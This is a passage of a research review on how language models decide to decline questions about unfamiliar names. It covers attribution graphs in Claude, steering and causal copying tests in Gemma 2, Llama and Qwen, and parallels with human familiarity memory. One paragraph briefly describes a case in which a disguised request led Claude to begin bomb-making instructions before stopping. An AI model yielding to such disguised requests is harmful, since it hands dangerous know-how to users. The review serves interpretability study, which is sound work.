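When the researchers asked Claude for Michael Batkin's sport, it apologised and declined to answer. In their graph for the first token of the apology, sports features promote the names of sports, which is presumably also how the model came up with pickleball when it had no chat formatting. But a stronger parallel path promotes the apology. This path centres on a group of features that the researchers label "can't answer". In other texts, these features fire where the assistant challenges the premise of a user's question or says it lacks the information to answer.

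Features that fire broadly on prompts in the chat format directly activate the can't-answer features, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that these are on by default in any chat. "Unfamiliar name" features activate them further. The separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names both activate the "unfamiliar name" features, which therefore also seem to come on whenever a name appears, whether or not the model knows it.

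The model must therefore have some way of turning the refusal off, or it would never answer anything. To find it, the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan and drew a graph for the can't-answer features instead of for the answer. The can't-answer features were all inactive or weaker than they had been for Batkin. Features related to Michael Jordan activate two further groups of features, "known entity" and "known answer", which inhibit the can't-answer features.

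In this account, the model declines because nothing in Batkin's name turns the refusal off, so it doesn't have to detect that he is unknown. This would also explain why the model guessed when given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", since without the chat format the can't-answer features lose their main input. However, the evidence that these features are on by default is a connection that appears in a few graphs. Recording them on thousands of ordinary chat prompts would test this more directly.

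### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

The next two prompts asked Claude to name one paper by a given researcher. The first was Josh Batson, who co-wrote *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude replied that he might be a researcher but that it could not confidently name a paper of his. The graph looked much like Batkin's. Features for the assistant's role and two features for unknown names activated the can't-answer features, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active. Batson, unlike Batkin, is a real person, so this refusal shows that the model lacked reliable information about him, not that it checked whether he exists.

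The other researcher was Andrej Karpathy, who is well known for his work on deep learning. Claude answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that recognising his name had switched off Claude's refusal, even though Claude could not name a paper of his. They found that several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, but more weakly than for Jordan. These features inhibited both the unfamiliar-name and the can't-answer features, so the model made a plausible guess instead of refusing.

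The Karpathy case shows that the label "known answer" overstates what the features track. They were active when the model gave a wrong answer, so they can't simply mark that it has the answer. They may track how much the model knows about a person, or only how familiar the name is. The example doesn't show which, partly because one wrong answer doesn't show that the model knows none of Karpathy's papers. The model might have associated a real one with him, but too weakly to produce it instead of the more famous title.

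### Changing the features

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by raising or lowering groups of features in Claude and reading the answers.

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate known-entity and known-answer features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Michael Jordan | Inhibit known-answer features | The model sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
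| Michael Jordan | Activate unfamiliar-name features | The model doesn't refuse |
| Josh Batson | Activate known-answer features | Can't-answer and unfamiliar-name features weaken and the model hallucinates, more strongly as the activation increases |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-entity and known-answer features | Can't-answer and unfamiliar-name features strengthen, and the model eventually refuses |

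The Batkin result is the most informative because the sport the model named was more or less random. Activating the known-entity and known-answer features stopped the model from declining but gave it no facts about Batkin, and the sports features then supplied a guess. In this circuit, then, whether to answer and what to answer are at least partly separate computations. The odd replies about Jordan probably came from the prompt, which asked for one word and left no room for a normal refusal.

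Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse in the Jordan prompt. This may be because the Jordan features were still active, so the known-answer features kept inhibiting the can't-answer features directly. The unfamiliar-name features might also matter less than the graph suggests. The same kind of test succeeded in Gemma 2 2B, which declined a question about LeBron James, though at a very high steering strength.

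Lindsey and colleagues report that interesting effects in Claude required steering strengths that were quite high relative to the features' activations on the original prompts. They take this, together with the failed test, as a sign that they found only some of the features and connections in the mechanism. Like the Gemma steering experiments, these tests therefore don't show what the features do at ordinary levels.

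### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts, and call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". Four prompts about four men therefore can't establish how often Claude declines in this way. Claude might refuse a question about an unknown city or song through a different mechanism, and the graph for such a prompt might be unreadable.

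Another serious limitation is that an attribution graph holds attention fixed. It therefore can't show whether recognition latents affect how much later attention heads read from a name, as the steering experiments in Gemma 2 suggested they do. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem in a different case study, where a disguised request led Claude to begin giving instructions for making a bomb before it stopped. They switched off features that mark the start of a new sentence. With attention held fixed, the model then refused outright, but when they let attention change, it went on complying. The traced circuit that switches off refusals could be missing a similar part of the computation.

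### Names the model half knows

Ferrando and colleagues' account of Gemma 2 is built around a latent that fires on unknown names and raises refusals. In Claude, refusal comes first, and recognition has to remove it. For Jordan and Batkin, the two designs lead to the same behaviour. They differ for names that the model has met but knows little about. A simple formula, which neither paper uses, makes the difference clear. Suppose the model refuses when

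$$b + u\,U - k\,K > 0$$

where $U$ is the activity of features for unknown names, $K$ is the activity of features for known ones, $u$ and $k$ are positive weights, and $b$ is the tendency to refuse that any question in a chat brings with it. In the Claude circuit, $b$ is positive, and the model refuses until $K$ is large enough. If an unknown-name signal has to trigger the refusal, $b$ is negative, and the model answers until $U$ is large enough. When a name activates neither kind of feature much, only $b$ is left. The default-on model then declines, and the triggered model guesses.

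The songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff show how much this could matter. If Gemma 2 2B refuses only when the unknown-entity latent fires, it should decline the 53% of titles on which that latent fired and guess on the rest. If it refuses unless the known-entity latent fires, it should decline all but 6%. These figures are only illustrative, because the song test measured the latents and not the model's answers, and because they treat each latent as either on or off. Ferrando and colleagues' main dataset can't settle the matter either, because it leaves out the names about which the model got only one fact right.

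The Karpathy case suggests that even weak recognition of a name can turn off a refusal in Claude. So a model that refuses by default isn't necessarily cautious about half-known names. It would probably decline when recognition is very faint, even if it could have answered, and answer once recognition passes some threshold, even if it lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues don't say where that threshold lies, and it probably depends on the question as well as the name.

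In Brzezinka's Polish study, Gemma-4-12B was the only one of twelve models that declined to answer without being told to. It refused questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those whose names looked least familiar in its activations. A familiarity measure based on how unevenly activity was spread over the MLP neurons ranked the refused names against the answered ones with an AUROC of 0.955, though seven refusals are very few. Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity predicted refusals little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. This is roughly what one would expect if refusal is on by default and recognition switches it off, since recognition would be near zero for all unknown names and could not rank them. But Gemma-4-12B also answered some questions about unknown entities, and the familiarity measure doesn't explain why it answered those and not others.

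### Testing the account in other models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the Batkin experiment on it, but they can look for similar circuits in open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for finding, visualising and verifying circuits of features. It shares two authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

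The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* uses this library to repeat the contrast between Jordan and Batkin on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan and 3.4% for Batkin, for whom its top guess was golf, at 12.1%. It has no default refusal to switch off. The post lists this as a difference from Claude, but a base model shouldn't have a default refusal if the refusal depends on the chat format and on fine-tuning.

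The author then added the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin to the Batkin prompt. With the features at twice their original strength, "basketball" rose to 12.5% and became the top prediction. At five times, it fell to 1.6% and the output stopped making sense. The post concludes that entity-recognition features are sufficient to induce hallucination. However, the 4,697 features very likely include some for Jordan himself and for basketball, so adding them might just copy Jordan's sport onto Batkin. In Claude, the known-answer features produced a random sport, which is better evidence that those features carry recognition but no particular fact.

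The post reports that removing all 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect. The author also looked for features shared by recognised names and found 106 that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. Removing these had less effect than removing 535 random features. The author suggests that recognition in Gemma 2 2B may be spread over thousands of features, or that the library's transcoders, which work one layer at a time, can't isolate it as well as Anthropic's. Both explanations seem possible, and the experiment covers only a few prompts.

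In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found a chat model whose default seems to be the opposite of Claude's. He asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions about events after its training cutoff, well-known earlier facts and obscure earlier facts. The model got 235 right, got 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which mention a year. It never declined any of the 296 questions about earlier facts, including the obscure ones, although it got more than half of them wrong. Kazei concludes that the model answers by default and that something about recent dates triggers the refusal.

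Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 latents for one that marks invented answers. He found none, though he did find a set that marks refusals. He takes this as support for the idea that the model makes up an answer by default when it lacks a fact. The search is weak evidence against Claude's circuit because it covered only the last layer at the last token of the prompt, whereas the recognition latents in other models are in the middle layers at the token of the name. Claude's circuit doesn't need a hallucination feature either, because hallucination happens there when other features switch the refusal off. Kazei's behavioural result is much more convincing.

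Steering Qwen3-1.7B produced a result similar to the Batkin experiment. When Kazei pushed the model away from refusing, most of its refusals turned into wrong answers and its correct answers stayed correct, so removing the refusal did not bring out hidden knowledge. When he pushed it hard enough towards refusing, every wrong answer began with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% of the responses ended up as refusals. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for Batkin explains the first token of an apology. An opening such as "I apologize" probably commits Claude to declining more firmly than "As of" commits Qwen, but the first token and the full response still need separate tests.

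Kazei ran the same questions through Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both models and Qwen answered 30 to 32% correctly. But when they failed on a question about events after the cutoff, Llama declined 97.5% of the time, Qwen about a third of the time, and Gemma somewhere in between. Models with similar knowledge can therefore differ greatly in how often they decline. Kazei attributes this to post-training. He notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had previously answered confidently and incorrectly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable.

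He goes further than the evidence in grouping Llama and Gemma 2 with Claude as models that refuse by default. Llama refused questions about recent events, so dates could have triggered its refusals, as they seem to in Qwen. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Gemma 2 2B without steering declined only a third of the questions about unknown entities, so it doesn't seem to refuse by default. Nobody has yet traced can't-answer features like Claude's in either model.

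Galeone and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes the relation between recognition and refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared a direction that separates real from invented entities with a direction that produces refusals. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12 in both the base and the chat model. They conclude that pretraining sets this relation. But they built both directions from the weights that turn the final activation into scores for words such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot", so the cosine may have stayed the same only because fine-tuning barely changed those weights. It is weak evidence about connections between features in earlier layers, where Claude's circuit links recognising a name to refusing.

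In a study of harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data, although such text does activate features for particular kinds of harm. They suggest that a model learns these concepts of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general refusal. The same could be true of names, since the recognition latents in Gemma 2 also come from dictionaries trained on a base model. If so, each developer's fine-tuning may connect recognition to refusal differently, or not at all.

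## Whether the model relies on these directions in ordinary use

Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues changed recognition features far more than ordinary text does. Their experiments don't show whether a latent makes the model decline to answer when it has only the value that a name normally gives it. Che and Li (2026) tested this for the two Gemma 2 latents in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* and found that the latents have very little effect at ordinary values.

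### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li distinguish four claims. A feature tracks a concept if its value differs between inputs where the concept applies and inputs where it doesn't. The Gemma latents do this, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. A feature controls a behaviour if changing the feature changes the behaviour. Steering tests this. A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour appears when the feature's value is copied from a case with the behaviour into a case without it. The model uses a feature if its behaviour depends on the feature's ordinary value, so that removing that value changes the behaviour.

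A direction can track whether an entity is familiar without affecting the model's behavior. Changing a direction can also alter that behavior even if the model doesn't rely on the direction in ordinary use, just as sand in the engine will stop a car although drivers use the brake.

Che and Li test sufficiency and use only within a feature's natural range, meaning the values it takes on ordinary inputs when nobody intervenes. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity latent's reading at the last token of the name ranged from −8 to 31.7, with a median of 4.8. (These are the readings before the autoencoder sets low values to zero.)

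Values outside this range are a problem because steering never affects one feature alone. Suppose a later part of the model reads the residual stream along a direction whose cosine with the steering direction $d$ is 0.05. Adding $400d$ shifts its reading by 20, even if it has nothing to do with names. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this spillover in *Look Before You Steer*. They took sparse autoencoder features linked to refusing harmful requests and measured how hard they had to push each one before refusals rose by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need a smaller push. In layer 20, the rank correlation between crowding and the required push was −0.29 for Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 for the 9B model. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also recruits nearby directions, which helps when those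 promote the same behaviour. If so, part of the effect of steering comes from features the experimenter didn't mean to change.

### Setting the latent to an ordinary value

When Che and Li repeated the published steering at a strength of 400, refusals rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. Counting refusals by matching stock phrases would have given 92.3% instead of 79.0%, so the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues reported is partly due to how they counted.

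A strength of 400, which adds $400d$ to the activation, raises the latent's reading by about 113, to a median of 117.8. That is almost four times the highest reading that Che and Li saw on any unedited question. The increase is smaller than 400 because the autoencoder reads an activation along one direction and writes it back along another, and for this latent each unit added along $d$ raises the reading by only about 0.28.

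To set the latent to a chosen value $z^*$, they used

$$r' = r + \frac{z^* - p(r)}{g}\, d$$

where $r$ is the residual stream at the name's last token, $p(r)$ is the latent's current reading and $g$ is the gain of about 0.28. They asked 400 new questions about unknown entities, and changed the latent at that one token only.

| Unknown-entity latent | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 148 of 400 (37.0%) |
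| Set to 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 154 of 400 (38.5%) |
| Set to 117.8, as under the published steering | 196 of 400 (49.0%) |

At the ordinary value, 18 answers became refusals and 12 refusals became answers, a net increase in refusals of 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The refusal rate barely changed even though the latent's median reading rose by nearly 11 units, more than twice the average gap of 4.6 units between unknown and known names in Che and Li's matched pairs.

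Setting the latent to the high value at the name raised refusals by 12 points, about a quarter of the 46 points that the published steering achieved. The published steering brought the latent to the same value at the name but also steered the tokens from there to the end of the prompt. The two figures come from different samples of questions, but they suggest that most of the published effect arises after the name, at tokens where nobody had claimed that the latent recognises anything.

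A null result like this could also mean that changing one token within the natural range never affects refusals much. Che and Li checked this with a refusal direction derived from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its average value on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts, so edits of ordinary size can work. However, they made this edit at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply, and the behaviour was a response to an explicit instruction. The method can detect an effect there, but a small contribution made at the name, many computations earlier, would be harder to find.

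### The alias test

Che and Li tested the known-entity latent by asking about the same thing under two names. "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" have the same answer, but the full title is the more common name. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised the share of correct answers by 11.2 percentage points and also raised the latent's activation.

If the latent were responsible for the better answers, copying its value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should improve the answers. Che and Li copied the latent alone and, separately, the whole residual stream at the same token. Copying the whole residual stream recovered 10.6 of the 11.2 points. Copying the latent alone changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6.

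The first of these results is expected from the recall circuit, because the model gathers facts about a name at its last token. The second bears on Ferrando and colleagues' suggestion that the latents regulate attention to the name and thereby the extraction of facts. If the model had gathered the facts at "BFP4F" but later heads weren't reading them, raising the latent should have improved accuracy. Either the facts weren't there, or the latent's effect on attention is too small to matter at ordinary values. But the alias test measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the latent contributes to the decision to decline.

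### Copying values between matched questions

For refusals, Che and Li matched each question about a known entity with a question of the same type about an unknown one, and exchanged the feature's values between the two. Call the known-entity question $c_0$ and the unknown-entity question $c_1$. Let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be the values that the feature takes on them naturally, and let $Y(c, z)$ be 1 if the model declines question $c$ with the feature set to $z$, and 0 otherwise. The natural contrast is the difference in refusal rates without any intervention:

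$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\,\right]$$

Installation puts the unknown entity's value into the question about the known one, and removal does the opposite. Each gives a share of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)\right]}{\Delta}$$

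Installation tests whether the feature's value is sufficient to cause refusals. If $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 1, that value alone makes the model decline questions about known entities as often as it declines questions about unknown ones. Removal shows how much the model relies on the feature, measured by how many of its refusals disappear without the feature's usual value.

Downstream rescue is another measure of use. The researchers edit an earlier layer so that the unknown name looks more like a known one, which changes the feature and makes the model decline less often. Then they leave this edit in place and put the feature back to its original value. If the refusals return, the earlier edit must have acted through the feature. With $Y_U$ for the outcome under the earlier edit and $Y_{U+R}$ for the outcome after the feature is back at its value,

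$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{U+R} - Y_U\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U\right]}$$

Che and Li's results for Llama 3.1 8B are a worked example. Their feature is a dense direction, computed without a sparse autoencoder by subtracting the average activation for one class of entities from the average for the other. Llama declined 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Installing the direction raised refusals for known entities from 120 to 280, a share of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it lowered refusals for unknown entities only from 299 to 287, a share of 12/179, or 0.07. The edit in an earlier layer lowered refusals for unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought back 13 of the 50 lost refusals, a rescue of 0.26.

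### How much the latents and directions carry

The table gives the shares for all the features, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
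| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

In the Gemma experiment, the model declined 45 of 148 questions about known entities and 86 of 148 about unknown ones, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value reproduced 12.2% of that difference, or about 3.4 points. This was a net increase of five refusals out of 148 questions, as thirteen answers became refusals and eight refusals became answers.

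Che and Li conclude that the published latents transfer only a small part of the natural contrast. The best estimates support this, but the intervals are wide. With 148 pairs, the data are compatible with the unknown-entity latent carrying anywhere from none to a third of the contrast. The 400-question test above is stronger evidence that that latent does little at ordinary values. The interval for the known-entity latent's high removal figure, 0.20, extends down to zero.

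The dense directions carry more information, as expected, because a difference of averages picks up everything that tends to distinguish known from unknown names, including whatever the sparse autoencoder splits over many latents. In Gemma, setting the direction's value for unknown names to its value for known names cut refusals by 17 points. This is the best evidence in these studies that Gemma's ordinary refusals depend on information about recognition at the last token of a name. But the direction could equally reflect how famous the names are, because fame also differs between the two classes.

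Installing the direction in Llama is nearly sufficient for refusal, but removing it changes little. In Gemma, removing it changes a lot, but installing it does much less. Che and Li point out that either operation can have an effect without the other, depending on how a feature combines with others. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of two signals marks the name as unknown. Installing one signal is then enough to cause a refusal, and removing one has no effect because the other is still there. If the model refuses only when both signals mark the name as unknown, removing one stops the refusal and installing only one does nothing.

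Llama looks like the "either" case and Gemma like the "both" case, but the match is incomplete. If Llama simply had a spare copy of the signal, the earlier edit should have disabled both copies, and restoring one should have brought back most of the lost refusals, but it brought back about a quarter. Some of the earlier edit's effect must therefore have bypassed the direction at that token.

Llama's asymmetry also agrees with the steering results of Ferrando and colleagues, who could increase its refusals but not reduce them. For Gemma, the steering and copying results disagree. Heavy steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma decline almost everything, but at natural values it is easier to make Gemma answer than decline. Heavy steering was therefore a poor guide to how Gemma ordinarily works.

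For comparison, the last row of the table shows features that the model does use. They come from a test of subject–verb agreement in Pythia, a very small model, which has to choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". The grammar features reproduce nearly the whole contrast. But the comparison favors them, because Che and Li edited 147 features at six layers together, on a task with a simple answer, while the entity tests changed one latent or one direction at one layer.

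The grammar features also show that the result depends on how one writes a value into the model. Che and Li searched for a change to the residual stream that would bring the autoencoder's readings almost exactly to the requested values. This method matched those values thousands of times more closely than adding the features' directions did, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. The later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's output, so a change that matches the requested values more closely in the autoencoder can still work less well in the model.

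### Detection without control

Galeone and colleagues used geometry to examine the gap between tracking and control. A probe separated their real and invented entities perfectly from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B onwards. But their detecting and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.12, which puts them about 83 degrees apart. A push along the detecting direction therefore moves the activation only 12% as far along the refusal direction, which would explain why a model could recognise an invented country and still describe its capital.

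Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02, so 0.12 is small but probably not due to chance. Galeone and colleagues also built a detecting direction from activations, by subtracting one group's average from the other's. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding the detecting direction made the model invent more answers. The two detecting directions were also almost perpendicular to each other, so calling either one *the* direction that detects unknown entities is misleading.

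The angle between the two directions depends a good deal on the lists used to build them, which contain words that might begin a reply. The detecting direction favours "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This". The refusal direction also favours "I", along with "No", "cannot" and "doesn't", but has "It" on the opposing side. The lists are so short that moving one word would change the cosine noticeably.

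Their title, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also overstates the failure. Amplifying a single latent didn't change refusals, but adding the detection direction that was built from words reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 fake entities, with no refusals on 50 real ones. This is less surprising given that the direction promotes "Unfortunately", a word that often begins a refusal. When they turned this direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for plausible-sounding ones, and the model wrongly declined one of 55 questions about real entities. They chose 15 degrees after a trial on 20 invented entities, where every angle tested produced refusal rates between 80% and 90%, so the exact angle probably doesn't matter.

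Galeone and colleagues show that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. One vector controls whether Gemma wraps its JSON output (a structured data format) in formatting marks, but a direction they built from activations for the same behaviour is also nearly perpendicular to that vector. They therefore treat the 83-degree angle as a description of the gap, not an explanation of it.

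Galeone and colleagues found similar evidence in other models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the angle is similar to Gemma's, with a cosine of 0.20, yet the model declined every question about an invented entity. They infer that Llama's refusals can't depend on the detecting direction they measured. But Llama answered questions about real entities, so information that distinguishes real entities from invented ones must affect its refusals by some other path.

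Most of Galeone and colleagues' conditions contained between 20 and 55 questions, and the spelling of the invented names may have made them easy to detect. They also mention briefly that switching off attention heads that carry a "known entity" signal made the model invent more answers. They count this as further evidence that detection and control differ. It looks more like evidence that the model was using those heads to decline to answer, but they give no figures.

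### Changing many latents at once

Vicentino switched off 200 latents together, 0.3% of the dictionary, in Qwen3.6-27B, where steering with a single latent hadn't improved calibration. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of switching off 200 random latents, which would usually count as finding the mechanism.

He then had Claude check the answers. On known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of right answers had fallen from 8% to zero. The edit did control a behaviour, but not the intended one, since it made the model confabulate more. Vicentino concludes that beating random latents is necessary but not sufficient for identifying a calibration mechanism.

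The starting figures are odd, though, because a model that answers 8% of questions about known entities correctly and 62% incorrectly doesn't seem to know them. Either the labels or the grading must have been strict. The share of responses that were neither right nor wrong fell from 30% to 23%. If most of those were refusals, the 200 latents may have been helping the model decline to answer, as one would expect of recognition latents, but the drop in correct answers makes this hard to judge.

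The gap between predicting errors and fixing them isn't specific to names. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. Across eight datasets, features at the last token of the prompt separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, close to what Ferrando and colleagues got for their uncertainty latent. Nourbakhsh and colleagues discarded features that mostly reflected the format of the questions, then changed the remaining ones individually at the tokens of the question and the answer options. This corrected only 0.189% of the models' errors, about one in 530, against 0.058% for random features, though the difference is statistically reliable.

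*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) analyses the same gap mathematically. Scoring latents by their activations is different from measuring the effects of editing them, and in the cases the paper tested, the two methods would select different latents. Ferrando and colleagues' separation score is based on activations, so nothing in their search favours latents that later layers use.

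### What these tests could miss

A defender of the recognition signal has several replies to the weak results for the latents, and Che and Li discuss most of them.

One possible explanation is redundancy. If several latents carry the same information, changing one leaves the others in place, and the model behaves as before. This might explain a low removal share, but not a low installation share. If any one of several copies were enough to make the model decline, installing one should have caused many refusals, as installing the dense direction did in Llama. The two Gemma latents scored low on both tests. A more likely explanation is that the signal is a sum over many latents that each supply a little of it, so adding or removing one makes little difference. The dense direction's stronger results in Gemma fit this.

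Another reply is that self-repair may hide some of the effect. Earlier studies found that when researchers disable an attention head or layer, later ones sometimes take over part of its work. Che and Li accept that such compensation could make the Llama direction's removal share of 0.07 and the weak rescues in both models underestimates. But neither their paper nor the others measured compensation here, so it is hard to say how much of the effect it hid.

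The strongest reply is that one token is too small a unit to test. Removing Che and Li's refusal direction at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 or 6 points, depending on the method, while removing it at every layer and every token lowered them by 45. The one-token edit alone would make a direction that strongly controls refusal look almost irrelevant. Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit was also broad, so its strong effect is compatible with the weak effect of removal at the name.

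But the broad edit can't show where in the prompt the direction matters. If it matters mostly at the end, it may be part of composing a refusal and have little to do with recognising anybody. The published steering results hint at this, since steering at the name accounted for only about a quarter of the effect.

These replies make it reasonable to think that the models use some information about recognition when they decline to answer. They don't support the more specific claim that Gemma relies on the two published latents. It isn't enough to answer each weak result by saying that the signal must be somewhere else. Someone who thinks it is spread over many latents has to find them and show that copying their values changes refusals.

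### Why the studies seem to disagree

The findings on Gemma 2 2B appear contradictory mainly because they come from different edits. Even for the same latent, the result depends on where the researchers changed it and by how much.

| Study | What changed | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Unknown-entity latent, pushed to far above its natural range at the name and at closing tokens | Nearly all questions declined |
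| Ferrando and colleagues | Same direction removed from all the weights that write to the residual stream | Large drop |
| Che and Li | Same latent, same high value, at the name only | +12 points |
| Che and Li | Same latent, high natural value, at the name only | +1.5 points |
| Galeone and colleagues | A different latent, in layer 22, amplified up to fifty times | None |

Steering strengths are hard to compare across studies because a coefficient of 400 can be a large or small push, depending on the norm of the residual stream at that layer. Ferrando and colleagues' push was about 2 times that norm. Galeone and colleagues' effective push in Gemma, applied across several late layers, was about 0.2 times the norm. It was 0.06 times the norm in their Llama model and 0.02 in their Qwen model.

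Features within one model also differ in how easily they steer it. Of 100 features that Khan and colleagues tested in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, most needed a coefficient between 2 and 10 to raise refusals by ten points, and 12 didn't reach that increase within the range tested. In layer 22, 27% didn't. Galeone and colleagues also amplified their latent in layer 22, without result, so it may be one of many features that are hard to steer with so late in the model. Khan and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, and their coefficients are probably too high because their keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals. Still, neither a failure to steer with one latent at one strength nor a success at an extreme strength is strong evidence of whether a model uses that latent.

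The most useful experiment would apply Che and Li's copying test to a whole group of recognition latents, at several layers and at every token of the name, as they did with the grammar features in Pythia. If copying the group's ordinary values from unknown to known names reproduced most of the difference in refusals, there would be much stronger evidence that the model relies on these latents. Anthropic could run the same test on the known-answer features in Claude by setting them, for Michael Batkin, to exactly the values they take for Michael Jordan.

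## Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Even a model that relied fully on its recognition signal could answer wrongly, because it can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer the question. Claude recognised Andrej Karpathy but still credited him with a paper he did not write. How often this happens depends on whether the signal tracks familiarity or recall. Familiarity means having seen the name before, whether or not the model can recall anything about who or what it refers to. Recall means retrieving the particular fact in question.

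### Familiarity and recollection in people

Psychologists draw a similar distinction in human recognition memory, the ability to tell that one has encountered something before. Yonelinas (2002) reviewed thirty years of research on recognition memory in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity*. Dual-process models assume that people can recognise a thing either by recollecting details of the earlier encounter or by assessing how familiar it seems. *Event-related potentials and the study of memory retrieval* gives the example of meeting someone we are confident we know but being unable to remember their name or where we met them.

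Some psychologists doubt that recollection and familiarity are separate processes. According to *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*, single-process accounts hold that both draw on the same kind of evidence, with recollection a strong memory signal and familiarity a weak one. In a more recent review, Yonelinas (2022) considers the two separable both in how they work and in the brain. On either view, familiarity comes in degrees. *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* describes it as a sense of having met something before, which may depend on a continuous signal of memory strength.

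The comparison between human memory and language models is loose. Human recollection retrieves an episode, such as where and when one met a person, whereas a model that completes "Beats Music is owned by" retrieves a fact and, as far as anyone knows, no memory of the page where it appeared. But in both, familiarity can be strong while the details are missing.

That sense can also mislead. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (Jacoby, Brown and colleagues, 1989), as described in Literary Hub's *All Publicity is Good Publicity*, students read a list of distinctive but unknown names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. They then saw a longer list that mixed some of these with famous names, such as that of the runner Roger Bannister, and judged which ones belonged to famous people. Students who made the judgment immediately did not take Weisdorf for a celebrity, but those who made it a day later mistook some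 of the unknown names for famous ones. The names still seemed familiar, but the students had presumably forgotten why.

A model could make the same mistake with a name that is common in its training text for some other reason. This may be why Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity latent fired on some new songs.

Familiarity can also be useful. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) proposed the recognition heuristic, a rule for choosing between two things that one knows little about. For example, a person who has heard of only one of two cities should guess that it has more inhabitants. The rule works because large cities come up more often in conversation and the news, and it would fail for a quantity unrelated to how often people mention a city.

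### Four combinations of name and fact

A model may or may not recognise a name, and may or may not have the fact the question asks for, which gives four cases.

The model recognises the name and has the fact when Claude answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

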